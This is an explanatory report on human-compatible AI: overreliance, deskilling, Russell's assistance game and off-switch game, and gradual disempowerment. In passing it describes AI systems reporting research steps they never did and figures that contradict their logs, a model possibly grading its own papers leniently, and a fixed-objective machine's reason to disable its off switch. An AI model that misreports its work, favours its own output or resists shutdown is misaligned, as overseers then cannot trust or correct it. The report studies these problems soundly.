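# Human compatibility as a design goal for AI, and how overreliance is measured

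## What human compatibility means

Human-compatible AI is AI that leaves its users able to judge, decide and act for themselves. Compatibility depends on how a system is used, so a program that usually gives excellent answers can still lack it if its users have stopped noticing the bad ones. Much of the research on human compatibility concerns overreliance, which is when people follow an AI or hand it a task that it doesn't do well enough to justify relying on it.

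Radiologists sort mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, into standard BI-RADS categories according to how suspicious they look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists categorize 50 mammograms, each displayed with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI but did not. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the supposed AI credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists categorized 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

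Those numbers don't show how the same radiologists would have done alone on the same images, because every reading came with a suggestion. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. The review also covers a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under the standard double reading, with 44% less reading work. So the same AI product could be very good for patients while the doctors who use it remain poor at spotting its occasional wrong suggestions, and an accuracy score for the program would measure neither effect.

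### Two uses of the phrase

The better-known use of "human-compatible" comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). The book is about how people can keep power over machines more powerful than themselves, which Russell calls the problem of control. He traces the problem to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. People can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, so a capable enough machine will end up pursuing something they did not want, and will have reason to resist anyone who interferes.

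Russell's remedy is three principles, which he restates in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. And the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. A machine built this way has a reason to defer to people and to let them switch it off, because it might be wrong about what they want. (The formal version is the assistance game, a model in which a machine serves a person while learning that person's preferences from what the person does.)

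Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, and for something closer to daily life, in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025, revised May 2026). They want large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to strengthen people's abilities and autonomy. In their view, a model that people overrely on may fail to be human-compatible however capable it is. Their concern is how a system affects the person using it, while Russell's is what the system is trying to do. A system can meet one of these standards and fail the other. A pocket calculator has no representation of anyone's preferences but does most of its users no harm, and an assistant could understand and grant all its owner's wishes yet leave the owner unable to do much without it.

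Russell would reply that such an assistant had not read the wishes perfectly. In a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he said that his first principle already covers this, because people in the long run do not want to depend on machines so heavily that they lose their own capabilities. A well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. In another interview, with Maciej Chojnowski, he called the danger of this enfeeblement real. He estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years on learning and teaching because civilisation would otherwise have ended. Machines that can run things unaided remove that incentive.

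The two uses of the term therefore overlap, at least in theory. People want to keep their abilities, among other things, so a machine that served all their preferences would protect those abilities. In practice the connection is weaker, because a machine mostly observes people asking for immediate help, and people rarely express their long-run wish to stay capable in those requests. This is a good reason to study the effect on users directly. From here on, this report uses "human compatibility" as Ibrahim and colleagues do, to mean that people who use the system keep their judgement, their skills and their ability to correct it.

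### Reliance and how it goes wrong

Reliance means following an AI's output or handing it a task, and it is not wrong in itself. A radiologist who changes a category to match the AI's is relying on it, and so is a manager who has it write a whole report.

Overreliance means relying on an AI when its quality on the task does not justify it. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. Underreliance means rejecting or not using an AI when relying on it would have been better. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors examining the esophagus for early signs of cancer, the examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI's suggestion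 supported it.

Researchers do not quite agree on what makes reliance excessive. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers for Microsoft, say that overreliance occurs when users start accepting incorrect outputs. Ibrahim and colleagues emphasize whether the system's capabilities warranted the reliance. These definitions usually cover the same cases, but not always. Suppose someone follows a program that is right 99 times in 100 and happens to meet the hundredth case. She accepted an incorrect output, but unless something about the answer should have made her suspicious, it seems harsh to say that she relied on the program too much. Someone who takes tax advice from a chatbot that is only guessing, and happens to get a correct answer, has relied on it far too much without accepting an incorrect output. Experiments mostly count accepted errors because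 they are easy to count, but overreliance ought to be judged by how good the system is at the task.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is the better guide and one's own judgement when that is better. It requires more than a good average score. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people who accept everything a very accurate system suggests will score well but are merely complying. These people would keep accepting its suggestions even if the system got worse.

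Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one explanation of overreliance, which can also come from haste or from an employer who treats the system as an authority. The term "automation bias" may also put too much blame on machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their diagnoses suffered to a similar extent.

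Dependence (Ibrahim and colleagues say "overdependence") is a lasting pattern of substituting a machine for one's own judgement and learning. A person can be dependent without ever overrelying, for instance by letting a program that writes good letters write all of theirs. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. The usual example is the colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews. Nineteen experienced doctors in four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of their unassisted examinations in the three months before an AI detection tool was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the drop, and Sánchez treats it as an early signal. Policy documents still mention it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines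 AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert assessment, lists what is almost certainly this result under risks to human autonomy.

### Why researchers count acts and not feelings

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and trust predicts reliance only loosely. Asking people whether they trust a system is therefore much easier than measuring their reliance on it, but can't replace it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because the workload leaves no choice.

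People's reported trust in AI can differ widely from how much they rely on it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 clinicians, most of them nurses, 21 short patient cases each. Every case came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. The clinicians rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about three quarters of a point lower on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted 374 of 748, exactly half. The trust ratings alone would have made them look fairly discerning.

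*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also finds a loose link between how much people say they rely on an AI and how much they follow its advice. The correlation was .425, so participants' answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behavior. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which is about choosing between AI advisors on personal and moral questions, cites earlier work finding that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it.

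Researchers who measure reliance by watching behaviour can mistake agreement for reliance. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw an incorrect AI diagnosis gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). Doctors who never saw the AI's diagnosis, which the researchers generated in the background, matched its errors in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). Some cases mislead both people and programs. Only the difference between the groups could be the AI's influence, and the study was too small to separate that difference from chance. For this reason, the better measures of reliance begin with cases where the person and the AI disagreed beforehand.

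### Misuse, disuse and advice

Most of these distinctions are older than modern AI. In a 1997 paper on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on a machine, which leads people to monitor it badly, and "disuse" for neglecting a machine that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it flew an Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

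Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rarely the target event occurs. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks and the alarm misfires on one healthy check in 100, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every true one and will sensibly learn to ignore the alarm. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine cannot do. Of their terms, abuse is the closest to a lack of human compatibility, because the fault lies with the people who built and installed the system.

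Separate research in psychology studied how people take advice from one another. In its standard set-up, a "judge" has to make a decision, an "advisor" offers an opinion, and the researcher records how much the judge's decision changes after the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how many studies of AI adopted this set-up from about 2020, with the AI as the advisor. It works very well for a radiologist considering a suggested category, but much less well for a long conversation with a chatbot, where the advice often doesn't arrive at a single moment.

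### What the claim asserts

A system is human-compatible if it meets four conditions concerning its users, but it can meet some of them without the rest.

1. Their reliance follows the system's quality. They lean on it more where it is good and less where it is bad, and if it gets worse, they lean on it less.
2. They still catch its errors. Someone can know that a program is good at mammograms and bad at legal questions, and rely on it accordingly, and nonetheless miss the one mammogram it got wrong. Passi and Vorvoreanu note that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures, which assumes that users can do this.
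3. They keep the abilities they want to keep. A program that never erred would pass on the first two counts and could still leave its users unable to work without it. The word "want" matters, since few people mourn their long division, and a doctor may reasonably feel otherwise about reading a scan.
4. All of this holds in ordinary use, with the real system, on a busy day, among the people who actually have it on their desks.

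The evidence is thinnest on ordinary use. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Of these, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Even experiments with professionals tend to be easier than working life in some ways and harder in others. The clinicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and won or lost points for their decision. A nurse on a ward seldom finds out so quickly. The recommendations in the study were also wrong in 11 of 21 cases, which is hopefully more often than on a ward.

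## Why keep human judgement intact, and which reliance is acceptable

The four conditions above assume that people's judgement is worth keeping, which is not obvious if machines will judge better than people do. Four arguments support the assumption. AI makes mistakes, and somebody has to notice them. People need judgement to supervise AI and correct it. Deciding for oneself is worth something even when a machine would decide better. And if most people rely on the same few systems, they may come to think alike and lose their influence over how their society runs. These arguments rest on different facts, so one can fail, for instance because AI becomes far more accurate, while the others still hold.

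### Somebody has to notice the errors

Most research on overreliance assumes that AI systems still get important things wrong, that some of these errors do harm if nobody stops them, and that the person using the system is in the best position to stop them. For example, the lawyers who filed six invented citations could have looked the cases up.

The usual objection to keeping human judgement intact is that AI keeps improving, so its errors will soon be too few to worry about. The improvement is well documented. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and measures how often human judges find the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent reached 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's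 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's announcement of its own model, *GPT-6 Astra*, tells users that they can delegate to it with more confidence and trust its judgement. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter post by someone who had early access to Fable 5.2, says the model's gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

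But gaps remain, including in ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on tasks from its staff's jobs and grading them by the standard it expects of staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Those two led Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. The models tended to settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so it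 would be unwise to leave all the checking to them. One organization's tasks are a narrow sample, and Epoch may have graded strictly because it was assessing candidates for its own jobs.

Other tests have found errors in work that looks finished. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes ShellBench, a test in which agents handle a simulated person's emails, calendars, receipts and bills. About 10% of attempts that generally produced the correct result still violated at least one safety criterion. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases.

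Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed a research integrity check, mostly because the system reported steps it never carried out. Some papers also contained figures that contradicted the system's own logs. Someone reading only the paper would have been unlikely to notice either problem. The check also has problems, because GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine systems, ran it and passed 11 of its own 15 papers but only 10 of the other 120. Perhaps it was the best of the nine at science, or perhaps it judged its own papers more leniently. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality about two thirds of the time.

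There are also errors that only the user can catch. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. An outside checker can verify a proof or a sum, but can't easily verify that it was the one the user had in mind.

In a different reply to the objection, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as systems improve, their output becomes more convincing and the remaining errors become harder to spot, so measuring overreliance matters more. This is plausible, but it proves less than they suggest. If a program gets one answer in ten wrong and its users catch 80% of the errors, two wrong answers in every hundred get past them. If a better version gets one answer in a hundred wrong and its users, who have stopped looking, catch none, one in a hundred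 gets past them, so they are still better off. After a tenfold cut in errors, more can get past users only if they were catching over 90% of them before.

The reply is stronger if the amount of work also changes. If people give the improved program ten times as many tasks, the number of errors they miss rises fivefold, and if they also give it more important tasks, the harm may rise by more than that. People tend to delegate more to better tools, so improvement weakens this argument but won't make it irrelevant soon. The argument also doesn't strictly require a person to catch the errors, since a second program can catch many of them, as the Carnegie Mellon check did. Anyone who thinks human judgement is worth keeping permanently needs other reasons.

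### How much harm there has been

A sceptic can also say that there is little evidence of harm. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the known cases are often isolated. To count them, they took 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI. Three language models classified each incident, based on its title and description, by whether people had relied on an AI without adequately checking or supervising it. All three classified 147 incidents, about 11%, as overreliance, and only these were counted. The yearly number has risen as AI has spread. Overreliance's share of all incidents has held up over the decade, though the researchers don't claim a clear trend.

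The labels are not very reliable. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78 of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. The published figures also don't quite match. The researchers say the sample held 50 incidents that the models had labelled as overreliance and 50 that they had not, but the results table puts the models' share of positive labels at 37%.

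If the table is right, the models wrongly flagged 11 incidents in the sample and missed 11. The misses matter more because the database contains eight times as many unflagged incidents as flagged ones. At the same rates, the true total would be near 300. This estimate is very rough and the sample contains a discrepancy, but it suggests that requiring three models to agree made the count too low.

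The larger problem is that the database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it misses errors that a user accepted and nobody ever discovered. Journalists' interests also affect what gets in. The cases are good evidence that overreliance causes real harm, but 147 of them (or 300) can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many times people used AI without incident.

Research on slower kinds of harm is scarcer still. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for threats to users' thinking and mental health. They found 10 among about 18,000 papers in 2025, and none at all on deskilling. One of their explanations is that some harms are easier to identify than others. A violent image is there to be seen, but a fading skill shows up only over many conversations, if anyone is looking. (Keyword searches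 miss papers that use other words, and a good deal of work on reliance appears in medical and psychological journals or at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they did not search.)

Ibrahim and colleagues likewise put the lack of evidence down partly to a lack of valid ways to measure overreliance, and say that long-term harms such as deskilling are too serious to wait for evidence. The point about measurement is fair, but it applies to nearly any feared harm that nobody has studied, so it is a strong reason to do the studies but only a weak reason to restrict anything in the meantime.

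### Supervising and correcting AI

An AI system can have the wrong aims as well as give wrong answers. The argument from supervision is that nobody can yet train a system and be certain what it will pursue, so people must be able to notice and correct problems. To do that, they need to be able to judge what the system is doing.

This premise is central to *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic writes that AI training is far from perfect and that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, which people need to be able to identify and correct. For now, it wants its models to prioritize not undermining human oversight, even above ethics. This approach relies heavily on the people doing the overseeing, and it would achieve little if they approved whatever came before them.

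Anthropic's usage policy from 12 November 2026 requires customers to have qualified human oversight of decisions that affect people's health, finances, legal rights, livelihoods or essential services, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Customers can meet this requirement only while there are people qualified to provide that oversight. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a reason to doubt that there always will be, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once a task looks likely to go to machines, firms and individuals stop investing in the human ability to do it, long before machines take over. If a hospital wants a doctor who can overrule its software in ten years, somebody needs to start training now, in a specialty that may look likely to be automated.

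One answer is that only a few people need this ability, just as drivers rely on engineers to inspect bridges. This seems right as far as it goes. The argument from supervision gives good reason to protect the judgement of doctors, auditors, safety researchers and the like, but hardly any reason to worry about someone who plans a holiday with a chatbot.

The objection that supervision will fail whatever the supervisors' skills is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect AI to work on a scale too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and they expect firms that insist on strict oversight to lose out to firms that don't. If they are right, keeping human skills sharp won't help much. But supervising a system does not always mean redoing its work. Anthropic's minimum is that people should be able to stop a model, which takes no expertise. It does take expertise to know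 when to stop it, and whether reassuring test results mean what they appear to mean. Confidence that a system is reliable ultimately has to come from somebody competent who checked. That is true even of a system that hardly ever errs, so this argument should outlast the one about noticing errors.

### When everyone leans on the same systems

Reliance that is harmless in one person may do harm when a hundred million people share it. If many banks use language models to interpret the news, a single misreading could lead them all to sell at once. Ibrahim and colleagues give this as an example of a governance risk, along with the shared faults of hospitals and infrastructure operators that buy the same system. They also expect people's ideas and phrasing to converge in the longer run.

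The evidence that AI help makes people's ideas more alike is mixed. Ashkinaze and colleagues' *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) has been cited as support, but in that experiment heavy exposure to AI-written ideas made the group's ideas more varied. Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024) is better support, because short stories by writers who had received AI-generated ideas resembled one another more than stories by unaided writers did.

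Uniformity can do harm even when the shared system is good. Suppose every employer in a town screens applicants with the same excellent program. Each employer hires better than before, but an applicant the program wrongly rejects has nowhere left to apply. When employers relied on their own varied and often poor judgement, the same person would probably have found a job somewhere.

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned more with power than with opinion. They ask why economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems need people in order to function, and they think this matters more than anyone appreciates because nobody has ever seen it absent. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to educate them and keep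 them reasonably content. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and payment for labour has been about 60% for over a century. Businesses produce what ordinary earners want because those earners have the money to buy it.

If AI does the work, that dependence weakens. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has much less reason to care what its citizens think. Ideas that harm the people who hold them used to die out with their communities, but they may persist if machines can keep spreading them. The systems could drift away from what people want even if no AI rebels. The paper calls this gradual disempowerment. In a milder version, people grow richer while controlling less of the economy. In a worse one, people cannot compete with machines for land and energy, and struggle to meet basic needs.

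The paper argues that people probably could not notice and stop this, because pressure in one area spreads to the others. For example, companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the gains on influencing law and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. The paper also argues that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

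*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs more defence than it usually gets. AI development depends on chip factories, power stations, investors and stable governments, and a society in which most people have lost their incomes may not keep all of these running. It may also vote for something drastic. Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is about timing. In their simplified economic model, wages rise in the early stages of automation and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. People might then feel no urge to resist until resisting had become difficult. The model shows only that events could happen in this order, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely that is.

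Gradual disempowerment is also a problem for human compatibility, and it can happen without overreliance. If AI becomes better than people at nearly all paid work, and everyone relies on it appropriately, following it whenever it is the better guide and not otherwise, people would still hand over nearly everything and be disempowered as a result. Helping people spot bad advice would not prevent this.

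The argument does support keeping people in some roles even when they are worse at them, as many countries keep juries without assuming that jurors outperform judges. Anthropic makes a similar point about power in its constitution. People trying to seize power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers and officials could refuse. AI might make that cooperation unnecessary, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as a conscientious soldier would. This would be valuable, but the safeguard would then depend on the training of a few models instead of on many independent people.

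### The calculator

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models pose a greater risk of deskilling than calculators, the standard counterexample to such worries. Losing some skill at long division is acceptable, in their view, because calculators are extremely reliable, the skill is narrow and separate from others, and mistakes in everyday arithmetic usually do little harm. Language models, they say, put at risk a broad set of connected abilities, including critical reasoning, writing and handling emotions, and are not yet reliable enough in those areas to serve as a safety net. Someone whose critical thinking deteriorates gets worse at evaluating information in general, including what the AI tells them.

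Their point about reliability gets weaker with each new model, but the point about foundational abilities does not depend on the error rate. Kulveit and colleagues make a version of the second point. A calculator did the arithmetic but left its user to understand the problem and decide what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly make that decision too.

It is still unclear how far losing one ability weakens others. Someone who stops writing routine emails may reason as well as before, or better because they have more time for it. The direct evidence of lost skill, from colonoscopy and classrooms, mostly concerns the tasks the AI had been helping with, so it doesn't settle whether the loss spreads. Broad deskilling from language models is a reasonable worry, and there is a mechanism that could cause it, but it is not yet established.

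People who use a calculator well keep enough number sense to see that 19 times 21 can't be 3,990 and that they must have typed an extra zero. Being able to check the answer makes the reliance safe, and it takes much less skill than producing the answer. In some work, though, the two take similar skill. A radiologist has to read a mammogram to check a suggested category for it, so people doing this kind of work can't keep a small part of the skill and let the rest go.

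### Deciding for oneself, and the charge of paternalism

Many people also think that running one's own life has value apart from how well it turns out, and that someone who always does what an excellent adviser recommends is missing something. This is hard to prove to anyone who doesn't already believe it. It is most convincing for questions that have no correct answer independent of the person asking. Ibrahim and colleagues mention life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements as areas with no clear benchmark. A career choice, for example, is good partly because the person can see why it suits her and is prepared to stand by it. She would get less from a machine that gave her the same answer without the reasons, though this hardly matters when she is choosing an electricity tariff.

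One objection is that people who value their freedom to decide may choose to rely on a machine. If an adult lets a chatbot plan her meals and answer her letters, that is her decision, and a designer who makes the chatbot withhold answers for the good of her character is overruling it. This would be paternalistic and inconsistent with respect for her autonomy.

The charge of paternalism has less force when a person's reliance on AI could harm someone else. A rule that radiologists must stay able to read scans unaided protects patients, and is no more paternalistic than a driving test. Telling people how often a system gets their kind of question wrong doesn't overrule them either. The question is harder when reliance mainly affects the person relying on the system, because people want different things at different times. A student may want her essay done tonight and also want to be someone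 who can write essays, and either wish could fairly count as her choice.

Anthropic's constitution permits the kinds of reliance that people "would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it, and Claude should simply supply it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. A person who relies on Claude for emotional support should get it, along with some sign that Claude cares about their having other good sources of support. Anthropic also considers paternalism and moralizing disrespectful, and wants Claude to respect people's right to make choices within their own purview, even harmful ones.

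Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic discusses "problematic forms of complacency and dependence". It argues that people can depend healthily on doctors and encyclopedias without being able to verify what they learn from them, provided that the source is reliable and that their trust would change if the source got worse. This is close to the first of the four conditions for human compatibility. In *Claude's new constitution*, its January 2026 announcement of the document, Anthropic says that the text shapes its models' behaviour through training but that their outputs might not always match it. The rules are therefore evidence of what Anthropic intends and not of what its models do.

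OpenAI's corresponding document, the *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), is less direct about losing skills. It describes the assistant as "a tool designed to empower users and developers" and sets the goal of maximizing users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI commits to optimizing responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

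According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI now treats emotional reliance as a safety risk and trains its default model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT. Reservoir Samples' *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post about how OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's personality, explains that the company doesn't give the assistant a fictional backstory or a fear of death because, the author thinks, these would invite "unhealthy dependence and confusion".

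These rules all let the developer decide what is beneficial, or what a person would endorse, and the developer earns money when people use the product. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no apparent economic incentive for companies to encourage users to disengage, which is partly why they argue for regulation and public information campaigns. It is also hard to tell from a conversation what people would endorse on reflection, since they mostly ask for immediate help.

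Researchers could test for it outside the conversation, though. They could show a student what she can write without the AI, and what similar students who never used it can write, then ask whether she would make the same choice again. Her answer would need careful handling, because she may have stopped caring about an ability she has lost, and a year of flattery from a chatbot may have contributed to that. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, what people want is partly a product of their culture, and AI is becoming a larger part of that culture. It would help to ask the same people before they start using the system as well as afterwards.

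### Which reliance is acceptable

These arguments and objections yield four criteria for judging whether someone's reliance on an AI is acceptable. The tool should be reliable on that kind of task, and its user should have good grounds for thinking so. The less reliable it is, the smaller the stakes should be, both in the harm an error would do and in how hard it would be to undo. Other important abilities, including the ability to check the tool, should not depend on the skill the person stops using. And the person should, on reflection, endorse relying on the tool, knowing the drawbacks. The table applies these criteria to some common cases.

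| Use | Reliability | Stakes | Do other abilities depend on the skill? | Endorsed on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult does sums on a calculator | Nearly perfect | Usually low | Few, given some number sense | Almost always |
| A shop owner has an AI write a script that sorts invoices | Good, and failures tend to show | Low, and easy to undo | Not for her | Probably, as she wants sorted invoices |
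| A student has an AI write essays | Often good | A grade now, and more later | Yes, reasoning and reading among them | Often not, if the student enrolled to learn |
| A radiologist accepts suggested categories without looking closely | High on average | A missed cancer | Yes, since overruling the AI takes the same skill | Hard to imagine |
| Someone asks a chatbot whether to end a marriage | No agreed standard | High, and hard to undo | Yes, the ability to understand one's own life | Depends on whether the person did the deciding |

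Strength on one criterion doesn't always make up for weakness on another. High reliability can partly make up for high stakes, which is how people come to accept autopilots. It doesn't make up for losing an ability that other abilities depend on. For example, a student whose AI-written essays are all excellent still can't write. The user's endorsement also matters little when the errors harm other people. A radiologist's considered decision to accept the AI's suggestions unread doesn't make this acceptable to her patients.

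In some cases it will stay hard to judge whether reliance is acceptable. A junior programmer who lets an AI write all her code may be losing the skill she will need to supervise AI-written code, or she may be sensibly declining to learn a trade that is about to disappear. The answer depends on how good the systems are in five years, but she has to choose now. Since an ability is usually easier to keep than to recover, it seems wise for people in her position to keep somewhat more skill than they expect to need.

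The criteria also apply to one person's use of one tool at a time. Every use in a country could meet them while the country's people still lost influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. Preventing that would require laws and institutions, and measuring individual users' reliance would help only a little at most.

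## How human compatibility relates to value alignment

Value alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want or value. Russell's well-known proposal for alignment relies on people judging a machine's actions for themselves, so overreliance can undermine it. Alignment can also affect human compatibility, because a system that serves people's wishes may change those wishes.

Researchers define value alignment in many ways. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers and found that many gave shallow definitions and some gave none. They define alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, and note that machines may shape human values as well as act on them.

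### Russell's principles and the assistance game

Russell wrote his three principles to prevent the failures caused by a badly specified objective. In a textbook example, a vacuum-cleaning robot earns a reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

The first principle, that the machine should serve only human preferences, does not require it to share them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and could easily learn that they desire coffee. The robot should aim for the person to have coffee, not desire coffee itself.

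The second principle, that the machine starts out uncertain about what people prefer, matters only if the machine can learn more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains that a machine that can't get further evidence can average over the possibilities and behave as if it had a definite objective. If it can still get evidence, it may do better by waiting or asking.

The third principle is that this evidence comes from human behaviour. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, interprets behaviour broadly, to include commands, requests, permissions, inaction and the social structures people have built. He also warns against reading behaviour too literally. Somebody who loses a game of chess has made a mistake, but a machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might infer that she preferred to lose.

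The assistance game turns these principles into mathematics. In its simplest form it has one human and one robot, and it runs as follows.

1. Chance picks a starting state of the world and a quantity θ (theta), which encodes the human's preferences.
2. The human knows θ. The robot has only a probability for each value that θ might take.
3. In each round, both see the state of the world and choose an action. Both score the same reward, which depends on θ.
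4. Each sees what the other did, the world changes, and the robot updates its probabilities.

The human and the robot share a reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though neither is told to. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind.

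Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would infer a general preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

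A person's choice is partly a way of communicating her preferences to a robot, and this works only because the choice depends on those preferences. In a simulation, a robot learned from demonstrations of how to move around a grid, and the researchers varied how closely it expected the demonstrator's behaviour to follow her preferences. The robot learned nothing when it expected no connection, and it did best when it expected her to be good but imperfect at acting on her preferences.

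### Letting a person switch the machine off

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch even if it has no instinct for survival, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine that is uncertain about human preferences would leave the switch alone. In their game, the robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

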